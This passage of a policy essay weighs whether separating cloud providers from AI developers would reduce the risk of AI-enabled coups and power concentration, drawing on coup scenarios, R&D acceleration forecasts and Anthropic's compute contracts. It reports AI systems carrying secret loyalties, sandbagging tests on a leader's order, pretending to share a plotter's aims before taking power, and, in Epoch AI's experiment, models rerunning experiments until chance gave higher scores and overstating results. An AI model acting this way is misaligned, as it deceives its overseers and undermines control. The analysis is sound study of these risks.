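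$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 10^{6} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10^{10}$$

The range is enormous, and the efficiency assumption is a guess, but even a million tireless workers would outnumber most countries' armed forces. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their effect because the new rulers could replace the strikers.

### Open and hidden loyalties

An AI workforce could be loyal to whoever leads the institution that uses it. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, since armies and governments will be under pressure to buy systems that follow the law. But a head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, and so can reasonably ask for robots that obey him. Suppose the manufacturer trains the robots to obey both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. In a constitutional crisis where the courts and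 the president disagreed about the law, nobody would know what the robots would do. Human officials have sometimes refused a leader's orders, as in 1973, when the American attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person, advancing that person's interests while appearing to serve the army or ministry that used it. Davidson and colleagues think the leader of an AI project is most likely to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the development work and few employees can see what is happening. Each generation of systems could then pass the hidden loyalty on to the next, and eventually to systems that control weapons.

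In April 2025, AI models with hidden loyalties were still a distant prospect, because the deception researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to discover. Detection may also improve. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which auditors who could examine a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. But a project with a large lead might be better at hiding a loyalty than any outside auditor is at finding it.

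### Concentration between projects and within them

AI systems' open or hidden loyalties are most dangerous if armies or governments come to rely on AI. Even without that reliance, exclusive access to the best systems could be enough to let a few people seize power. If everybody had equally capable AI, a plotter's opponents could use theirs to discover and resist the plot. A few people with far better AI than anyone else would not face that obstacle.

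Davidson and colleagues distinguish two ways that control of the best AI could become concentrated. In concentration between projects, one developer, or very few, gets far ahead of the rest. In concentration within a project, a few people inside it control its best systems.

Sole control of AI and a large capability lead can each exist without the other. Suppose eight companies have equally good models, and in each company only the chief executive can use the best version without safeguards. No company has a capability lead, but eight people have powers that nobody else has. Now suppose one government project is years ahead, but the legislature, the courts and several agencies can all inspect its systems and must approve dangerous uses. No single person controls that project, despite its lead. Davidson and colleagues think that having only one frontier project makes a coup significantly more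 likely, but that a serious risk remains even with several similar companies.

The table lists the causes they give. The last column is an inference from the separation proposals discussed earlier.

| Cause of concentration | Where it acts | Effect of separating clouds from models |
|---|---|---|
| Training becomes too expensive for most developers | Between projects | Fairer access to compute, but less money for laboratories that a cloud company supports |
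| AI takes over AI research, and the leader speeds up | Between projects | Little, unless competitors get more compute |
| A government merges projects on security grounds | Between projects | None |
| A project withholds dangerous capabilities from most of its staff | Within a project | None |
| AI replaces the researchers who had access | Within a project | None |

Separation restricts what a company may own, so it would not reduce the concentration of control within an AI project. If Google sold its cloud business, the same executives would still decide who in its AI laboratory could use an unreleased model, and with which safeguards. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow even without bad intentions, because a company has good reasons to keep an AI that is superhuman at hacking away from the public and most employees. A chief executive could then demand an exemption, perhaps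 citing productivity, and few people would be able to refuse.

Outsiders might not know any of this had happened. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, developers did not have to disclose publicly what their in-house models could do. A leader with a secretly loyal model could also tell it to do badly on tests.

### From a lead to a government

A group with sole access to the best AI could gain political power in several ways. With superior hacking skills, it could disable some of an army's robots and take over others. It could also design and build its own weapons in secret, because AI would do work that now takes thousands of people, any of whom might reveal the project. A head of state might not need force, because a vast staff of AI strategists and lawyers could help him win elections by large margins, prosecute opponents selectively and find loopholes in the constitution until the legislature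 no longer mattered.

In one of Davidson and colleagues' illustrative scenarios, an attempt to enforce competition law sets off a coup. A company automates its own research and then much of industry, building a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up because of its monopoly power, the chief executive orders the robots to make drones, which he uses against military and government leaders.

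A footnote explains why antitrust law might come too late. Lawsuits take years, American law allows a monopoly that involves no misconduct, and an executive can hide a company's size behind subsidiaries and allies. A break-up would be safest before the company had factories that it could convert to making weapons, but by then it might not have broken any law. A statute like Ramzanali's draft avoids this problem because it doesn't require a violation. But it would let the company keep its AI, and it doesn't restrict factories or robots.

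### Which remedies resemble competition policy

Davidson and colleagues propose many measures, most of which have little to do with market structure. The comparisons in the right-hand column are not theirs.

| Remedy | What it involves | Resemblance to competition policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of use | AI follows the law and refuses to help anyone insert hidden loyalties | None |
| Audits | Independent experts examine models, training data and code | None |
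| Internal security | Even senior executives cannot bypass safeguards | None |
| Disclosure | Developers report capabilities, including those of in-house models | Slight |
| Sharing capabilities | Auditors, officials, legislators and sometimes the public get access | Partial |
| Several suppliers | Armed forces buy AI from independent projects | Strong |
| No single national project | Governments avoid merging developers | Strong, as in merger control |
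| Vertical disintegration | Different companies control different stages of AI production | Very strong |

The remedies that don't resemble competition policy do the most to limit concentration within a project. Their weakness is that the people they restrain often run the project and could remove the restraints. Davidson and colleagues accept this but think the measures would still help, because a company and a government can write some rules into contracts that neither can change alone, and because removing a safeguard would alert others. They also suspect that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

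Practice is far from these proposals on outside audits, for example. Under their White House commitment, the companies keep audits in-house, and Görgen notes that no public authority would receive reports.

A competition authority that ordered a company to share its AI capabilities would normally give rival companies access on commercial terms. Davidson and colleagues would choose mostly different recipients. They would share political and strategic abilities widely, but give hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems. They would limit military abilities to a few users, overseen by several government bodies. Giving five rivals a superhuman hacking system would shrink the leader's advantage, but criminals and foreign spies could then steal it from any of those rivals too.

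Buying from several suppliers is less straightforward than it seems. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of delivering systems with a hidden loyalty, independently of the others. An army with one supplier has a 10 per cent chance that all its AI is compromised. With three suppliers that chance falls to 0.1 per cent (0.1³), but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

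Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a third of an army could be enough if the rest stood aside. Having three suppliers is therefore safer only if the trustworthy systems can watch the others and resist them, as Davidson and colleagues intend. They also warn that the suppliers would not really be independent if they all built on one project's AI. Separating clouds from models would not solve this problem, because it doesn't create another leading project.

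Vertical disintegration comes closest to structural separation. Davidson and colleagues suggest discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips, and encouraging specialists that adapt models and sell access to them. They give the idea one line and a footnote, saying only that it would distribute decisions between companies. It would probably help because a plotter who depends on other companies needs their cooperation, or at least their ignorance. A cloud company might notice a sudden change in how a developer was using its computers. But it could not easily tell what the computing was for, and it would have a strong commercial reason not to offend its largest customer. Even so, the plotter's dependence on other companies is probably the best argument for separation as a protection against coups.

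### How much of the risk comes from companies

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, gives estimates for the main ways a very small group could take control. Its pseudonymous author puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

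The method combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges. The numbers are most useful as one person's ranking of the dangers. They don't independently support *AI-Enabled Coups*, since both come from Forethought.

Heads of government play a part in most of that 23 per cent. In the likeliest scenarios, either an autocracy takes the lead in AI from democratic countries, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 per cent. Their main obstacle is their own government, which would probably notice a company's growing power and be able to stop it.

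A rule on who may own an AI company is aimed at that 8 per cent. Even if it worked perfectly, it would remove at most

$$\frac{8}{23} \approx 35\%$$

of the risk, leaving a chance of about 15 per cent. The limit would be higher if the rule also prevented partnerships between companies and heads of government, but it is hard to see how it would. A president needs only one willing developer, and having more of them to choose from might make it easier to find one. On the other hand, the president's opponents could turn to the remaining developers for help.

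Structural separation would fall well short of 35 per cent, because it acts only on concentration between projects. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the company risk comes from one project getting far ahead of the others, and that separation prevents a quarter of that half. The saving is

$$8 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$$

percentage point, which reduces the total from 23 to 22 per cent. If separation also slowed American developers enough to add one point to the chance that an autocracy overtakes them, the benefit would disappear.

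None of these figures is the chance of a coup in any one country. A company leader who took over the United States but not the rest of the world might not count towards the 8 per cent. So someone who cares mainly about American democracy could reasonably worry more about companies than nonplus does.

### Could a government stop a company?

The main objection to the idea of a company coup is that a company's data centres are large and easy to find, and a government can cut off their power or arrest the managers. This is also the reason nonplus gives for the low figure, and Paul Christiano's 2014 argument about confiscation rests on much the same point.

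Davidson and colleagues reply that a government can act only on what it knows, and that AI could make a military build-up much faster and more secret than ever before. The government might also depend on the same company for its own AI, including the systems it would use to investigate. These replies are convincing if the company is years ahead of its competitors, but much less convincing if several are close behind and would gladly help the government.

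If states can reliably stop companies, the person who commands the state becomes the greater danger. A head of government can order a developer on security grounds to hand over its best system, and may already control the army. A rule on company ownership would not restrict him.

Replacing people with AI is also risky for the plotter. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to share his aims. The coup could succeed at first, but the systems could then take power themselves.

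### Could competitors catch up?

Another objection is that capabilities spread. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of developing a frontier model was rising about 2.5 times a year, while the compute needed to reach any given level of performance was falling to a third each year. If a frontier model costs $1bn today, matching it would cost about $330m next year and $110m the year after, assuming the price of compute doesn't change. A new frontier model would by then cost $6.25bn. Fewer and fewer developers could therefore afford to build a frontier model, even though many could afford to match the previous year's best.

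So far, frontier AI development seems to have spread more than it has concentrated. Davidson and colleagues use Epoch AI data in which four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty did after that, though they still expected the number of frontier projects to shrink. Since then, the OECD's count of developers offering the best quality at some price has risen, and first place on Epoch AI's capability index has usually changed hands within weeks. This is fairly good evidence that no public model has a decisive lead. It doesn't cover in-house models, and even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development.

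Spreading capabilities widely isn't necessarily safe either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, treats concentration as potentially dangerous, but also diffusion, because governments may be unable to monitor powerful systems that many people have. It adds that concentration alone isn't enough to show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone predicting one also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Davidson and colleagues explain this for a coup, but each of their routes to one requires several things to go wrong at once.

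### Power without a coup

Some researchers think a coup is the wrong thing to worry about, because a company could become dominant legally. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their analysis. A company with a lasting monopoly on the best AI could grow faster than the rest of the country until it controlled most of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how the company could make such an advantage permanent, for example by buying up semiconductor materials or the best sites for generating power before others realised how valuable they were.

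No company is close to this today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, none earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Suppose a company did reach 1 per cent, and that its income then grew by a fraction $g$ a year while the rest of the world economy grew by 3 per cent. It would match the rest of the world after

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln\left(\frac{1+g}{1.03}\right)}$$

years, which is about 12 years at 50 per cent growth and 30 years at 20 per cent. Governments would have plenty of time to notice, unlike in a secret military build-up.

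Voters might notice political power shifting to whoever controls the best AI and do nothing. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described a future in which Americans keep voting and getting richer while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Sitaraman (2026) argues in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* that concentrated wealth already threatens constitutional democracy from within and can corrupt how a democracy deals with other countries.

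Structural separation could do more to limit political influence bought with AI profits than to prevent a coup. One owner of chips, clouds, models and applications could collect the profits of every layer and spend them on politics. Four separate owners would each have less money and would sometimes lobby against each other. But they could still lobby together for low taxes and weak regulation, and a model developer with a lasting monopoly might end up with most of the profits anyway.

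Separation would help much less if people lost power without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state in this way. Governments and companies have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces them, that reason weakens, and a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits depends less on its citizens. Competition drives the process, because a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them with AI. A remedy that made AI markets more competitive could therefore speed it up.

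## How a lead of months could become decisive

The best public models are only weeks or months apart. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that even a lead this small could let a company overpower a government once AI does most of the work of improving AI. When she wrote this in June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years.

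### From a gap in time to a gap in capability

While progress is steady, a developer three months behind has models about as good as the leader's were three months ago. If AI starts to speed up AI research, the leader makes much more progress in three months, so the same delay leaves a much larger gap between the two developers' models.

Suppose two developers are three months apart, and each advances ten times faster once its AI can do the research. The leader reaches that point on 1 January and the other developer on 1 April. In between, the leader makes 3 × 10 = 30 months of ordinary progress. On 1 April it is therefore 30 months ahead, roughly the distance between the best models of mid-2024 and those of late 2026. In general, if $d$ is the delay and $s$ the speed-up, the gap in months of ordinary progress is

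$$G = s \times d$$

With a speed-up of only 1.5, the gap would be 4.5 months, not much more than before. With the speed-up back at ten and the delay halved to six weeks, it would be 15 months. A policy that halves the delay therefore halves the gap, but the speed-up determines whether the gap is an ordinary commercial lead or something much more worrying.

Once the second developer's AI can do the research too, both developers advance at the same speed, so the leader stays 30 months ahead until progress slows down. If the speed-up instead keeps growing as the AI improves, the leader is always faster and the gap widens.

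The example makes the change too sudden, though. If the leader advanced at twice the normal speed in January, four times in February and eight times in March, it would make 14 months of progress instead of 30. KatjaGrace pointed out in 2014 that before a project's own AI does most of the work, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, so everybody else is probably advancing quickly too.

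Cotra expects police forces and armies to need AI to protect people from other AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. She worries that if one company's AI were far better than all the others, a government might have to use that AI to defend against it. Americans could end up having to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". The company could also keep the system to itself and use it to design weapons, which is one of the routes in the coup scenarios that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

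### What separation does to the delay

Separating cloud providers from model developers could shorten the second developer's delay. If that developer is behind partly because its cloud supplier restricts its access to chips, separation and a duty of equal treatment would get it more chips sooner.

The delay could also stay the same. An independent cloud company has no reason to favour one developer over another, but it still wants to sell to whoever pays most, probably the leader. If an hour on a chip is worth $3 to the second developer and $8 to the leader, whose AI makes better use of it, the leader can offer $4 and get the chip.

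Or the delay could grow, because some of the leader's competitors depend on a parent company. Under a strict rule such as Jayapal's, Google's laboratory would lose its parent's money and might lose its chips too. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose much less. If Google's laboratory were in front, its loss would shorten the lead instead.

How much any of this matters depends on whether compute or ideas hold research back. Researchers think of ways to improve a model and then need chips to find out which ones work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

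$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour, human and AI combined, and $C$ is the compute available for experiments. Doubling both doubles the speed, while doubling compute alone raises it by 37 per cent. The exponent on compute would be close to one if compute were the main limit, and close to zero if ideas were, in which case extra chips would barely increase the speed.

Suppose the leader needs nine more months to build an AI that can do the research and its competitor needs twelve. Once built, each developer's AI multiplies its research labour by 66, which gives a tenfold speed-up under Greenblatt's exponents. Separation immediately raises or lowers the competitor's compute for experiments by 20 per cent and doesn't affect the leader's. The last three columns show the gap between the two developers, in months of ordinary progress, when the competitor's AI can do the research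 too.

| Exponent on compute | Speed-up | Gap without separation | Competitor gets 20% more compute | Competitor gets 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ideas are the main limit) | 43 | 130 | 120 | 142 |
| 0.45 (Greenblatt's value) | 10 | 30 | 21 | 43 |
| 0.9 (compute is the main limit) | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 8.6 |

If compute is the main limit, the extra chips remove about three fifths of the gap. But the gap was already under five months, because even a large number of AI researchers can't achieve much without more chips. If ideas are the main limit, the gap is more than ten years and the extra chips hardly reduce it. Separation therefore works best when a lead is least dangerous. With Greenblatt's exponents, separation could make a real difference in either direction, and a badly designed rule would widen the gap more than a good one would narrow it.

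These numbers are only an illustration. They leave out what a developer gains by training larger models, and they apply only if the competitor's extra chips don't come from the leader, since losing chips would also slow the leader down.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence about the speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

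The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Across that range, a three-month delay equals between 3.3 and 8.7 months of ordinary progress, far less than 30.

The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump, but he thinks the in-house models rule that out.

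A doubled pace may also conceal a much larger change in the researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute isn't growing any faster, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
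2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold.
3. The easy discoveries go first. After several months at the faster pace, keeping it up takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra stresses that the figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar one of about twelve. By the same square-root rule, making methods improve ten times as fast through labour alone would take a hundred times the labour.

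Compute therefore seems to be a serious limit, though it has not yet stopped the acceleration. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which some economists had endorsed. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress later. For example, some improvements may only appear when developers train at a larger scale.

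Tadepalli gives compute an even larger role. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy more chips to test their ideas. Once he counts those chips separately, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is writing about compute for experiments. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than data on its spending would be. He concludes that the argument favours rules restricting research compute. Unlike separation, such rules would act directly on the acceleration.

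Part of a lead is also know-how. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If it is right, its competitors lack some of its know-how as well as chips. A rule that made Amazon or Google sell a business would not give those competitors Anthropic's methods.

### When AI might do the research by itself

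The METR report changed some forecasts dramatically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of that happening by November.

They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously, the most bullish of them had given even odds of one arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

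The forecasters' methods give quite different dates. Extending the recent pace in a straight line points to the second half of 2027, and extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them points to mid-2028. The main model, restricted to paths that match a 1.7-fold acceleration, gives a middle estimate of February 2027, or later if AI's contribution was still small in May. Much of this depends on data from one company, so agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. As recently as August, the group had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its timelines "haven't changed much".

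In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below half. But he reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2014 thought a company could gain a decisive advantage only from a very fast jump, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Christiano thinks AI systems themselves could take over within six to twelve months.

If the forecasters are roughly right, separation would come too late. Ramzanali's draft gives cloud companies twelve months to comply, so even a law passed on the new Congress's first day in January 2027 would not require separation until January 2028.

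An experiment by Epoch AI gives a reason to expect more time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can make an AI research discovery from start to finish. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on it. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, and asked it to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

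Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and some of its gain came from outside the rules of the task. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also reran almost identical experiments until a run scored higher by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. A human would have to check everything the models produced, which would cancel some of the time saved. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still couldn't match the paper, even though it was probably in their training data.

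This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because METR measured a company where people and AI work together, while Epoch AI left the models to find an idea by themselves. Anthropic made a similar distinction in June. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, with humans making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. AI could therefore double a company's pace without being able to replace its researchers, in which case the tenfold speed-up in the example has not begun.

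The experiment is still a weak basis for predicting 2027. It covered one discovery, and developers have already replaced both of the models that had not seen the answer. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. OpenAI's researchers also use Sol throughout their development work, according to The Decoder, so both OpenAI and Anthropic may be speeding up.

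### The American atomic monopoly

Even a 30-month lead would be decisive only if the developer could turn it into power over other people. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That lead was far longer, in calendar time, than any AI developer has had recently, but it did not bring dominance. In that time, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

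A lead in inventing a weapon may not be decisive, because building an arsenal takes time. The United States had about nine nuclear bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and it needed bombers to deliver them. An AI developer would have a similar problem. If it is three months ahead and makes software progress ten times faster, it gains 30 months of software progress but only three extra months to build drones or factories. Hacking would not require factories, so a short lead seems most dangerous in an attack on computer systems. Unlike a bomb, an AI could also do the work of running a country after an attack.

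The American government also had a lot to lose. One participant in KatjaGrace's reading group doubted that it would have accepted a gamble with even odds of world dominance or destruction. An AI with no aversion to risk might take that gamble. A reckless chief executive might too, but he would need enough people or AI systems to go along with him.

The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than American intelligence expected, which had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union copied it for its first test. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Such a theft would shorten a lead much more than fair access to compute would. But it would give the system to another government, which would do little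 to help an American court or legislature resist a company at home.

The atomic case suggests that a lead is not enough for dominance when the other side is a large state with time to respond. It is weaker evidence about a lead that takes the other side by surprise. The same reading group discussed Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire in the Americas with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of the AI Futures forecasters, replied that an AI would find allies too.

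Christiano suggested that a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent if AI research capacity quickly went from being a small part of those resources to being most of what mattered. He thought this was unlikely, and that it would be easier to prevent if people saw it coming.

### Selling every model and obeying the law

Cotra considers keeping several companies level with each other, but she thinks this would be hard to engineer and that a tighter race would leave less time for alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and for controlling systems that might be misaligned.

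The arithmetic supports her. A developer with a three-month lead can pause for up to three months to test a dangerous system and still be first. If separation halves that lead, the gap at a tenfold speed-up falls from 30 months of progress at the ordinary pace to 15, but the longest possible pause also falls, from three months to six weeks. The leader might not use the time for safety, and in that case a shorter lead is better because it gives the company less power. But someone who worries more about AI escaping human control than about a chief executive taking power could reasonably prefer a responsible leader with a long lead.

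She would instead require companies to sell any model they use in-house to anyone who wants to buy it. This addresses the part of the problem that separation does not, because the leader could no longer keep its best model to itself. In the example, the second developer could buy the leader's AI researcher on 1 January and immediately speed up tenfold. It would then stay three months of ordinary progress behind instead of falling 30 months behind.

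That only works if the second developer can fully use the model. The law would have to stop the seller from setting an absurdly high price or forbidding customers to use the model for AI research. American companies generally have no duty to deal with their rivals, so this would require a new statute. The buyer would also need compute. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than the public does. Selling the model and sharing the chips fairly would therefore work better together than either would alone, and this is probably the most useful thing a remedy for foreclosure could contribute.

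Selling a model to "anyone who wants to buy it" is dangerous because a model that can find weaknesses in important software is useful both to people who repair the software and to people who attack it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would give such abilities to defenders first. Combining Cotra's rule with Jayapal's testing would avoid some of the harm, provided the developer couldn't use the model either until it had passed. This restriction would also remove the developer's private advantage during the months of testing, though it would slow safety research along with everything else.

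Cotra's other remedy would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls so that not even the chief executive could secretly change that. The company would keep its lead, but the lead would be less useful to a plotter because the AI would refuse to help him break the law. This remedy would not stop a company from becoming dominant lawfully. It also assumes that the training works, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

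Cotra acknowledges that both remedies need an outside body to check that companies comply. The closest existing example is METR's work at Anthropic, which was voluntary. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, according to Lorica, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. An inspector looking for a hidden model or a secret loyalty would need the right to search without the company's permission.

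Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought it more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies and that the executive branch would decide what the models are for and who gets them. The officials who were supposed to enforce a sale rule would then have a reason to suspend it.

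## Claude Mythos Preview and a lead held on rented computing

In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other developer's known model, and Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public. Anthropic had built the model on computers rented largely from companies that develop competing models. Mythos Preview is therefore the closest thing so far to a test of whether a developer needs its own cloud or chips to take the lead.

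### What the model could do

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a 16-year-old line of video software code that automated tools had run five million times. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

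Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, includes scores on CyberGym, which uses 1,507 tasks to test whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, on 67 per cent, so the new model failed about half as often. Mythos Preview also succeeded every time on 35 challenges from an older test, Cybench, which is therefore no longer much use for comparing the best models.

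Those scores show how far Anthropic had moved beyond its own earlier work. The evidence of a lead over competitors comes from outside testers. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete their simulated attack on a company network, which they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulated networks were fairly easy targets, though, with no active defences and weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, and breaking into one is far easier than defeating a state's armed forces.

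### Who was allowed to use it

Anthropic withheld the model because the skills that help a defender repair software also help an attacker break into it. Its safety policy did not require this. It gave access to eleven named partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. They were the three largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, Apple, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

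The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100m of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4m to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with a larger programme. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, but security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

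### Computers that belonged to competitors

Anthropic spent $482m on property and equipment and $8.9bn on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's filing for its public share sale. The first figure is about 5 per cent of the second because Anthropic rents almost all its computing. It runs its models on Amazon's and Google's own chips and on chips from Nvidia and AMD.

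The largest contracts are recent. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, taken from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 |
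| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 to 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 |

All four suppliers also develop their own AI. Anthropic's staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, before any of the four contract periods began, so these contracts can't account for the model. At the end of 2025 Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were $54.6bn, about a fifth of what they were six months later. Anthropic built the model with much less rented capacity than it has now.

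Anthropic rents computing from competitors, and it warns investors that these suppliers may put their own need for compute first and may learn things about its business that help them compete. It also depends on them to reach customers. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

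Anthropic has been short of compute for years because customers wanted more than it could supply, and it admits it underestimated its own needs. The shortage isn't evidence that anyone cut it off. Anthropic also has several suppliers and has built software that moves work between different chips and clouds, so a refusal by any one supplier would be less damaging.

Anthropic is now trying to depend on them less. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and has other companies run dedicated data centres for it, the first of which opened in 2026. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2bn over five years. Ramzanali's exemption for private data centres would allow this. Jayapal's framework might not, depending on whether leasing a data centre counts as owning one. Anthropic still relies partly on its suppliers' money for this infrastructure, with up to $42bn of financing from Broadcom,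 $20bn from Google and $15bn from Amazon.

### What Amazon and Google owned

The Federal Trade Commission looked at these relationships when they were much smaller. Its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. By then Amazon had invested $8bn in Anthropic and Google $2.55bn.

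The FTC's staff found that cloud companies received shares in the developers and some of their revenue. The developers got discounted compute, but had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud. The staff named three things to watch:

- whether other developers would find it harder to get compute and engineers;
- whether the partners would find it expensive to change supplier;
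- whether the investors would learn sensitive information that they could use in their own models.

These are all concerns about market power. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and it combined the companies' answers to protect trade secrets, so it's often unclear which terms applied to Anthropic.

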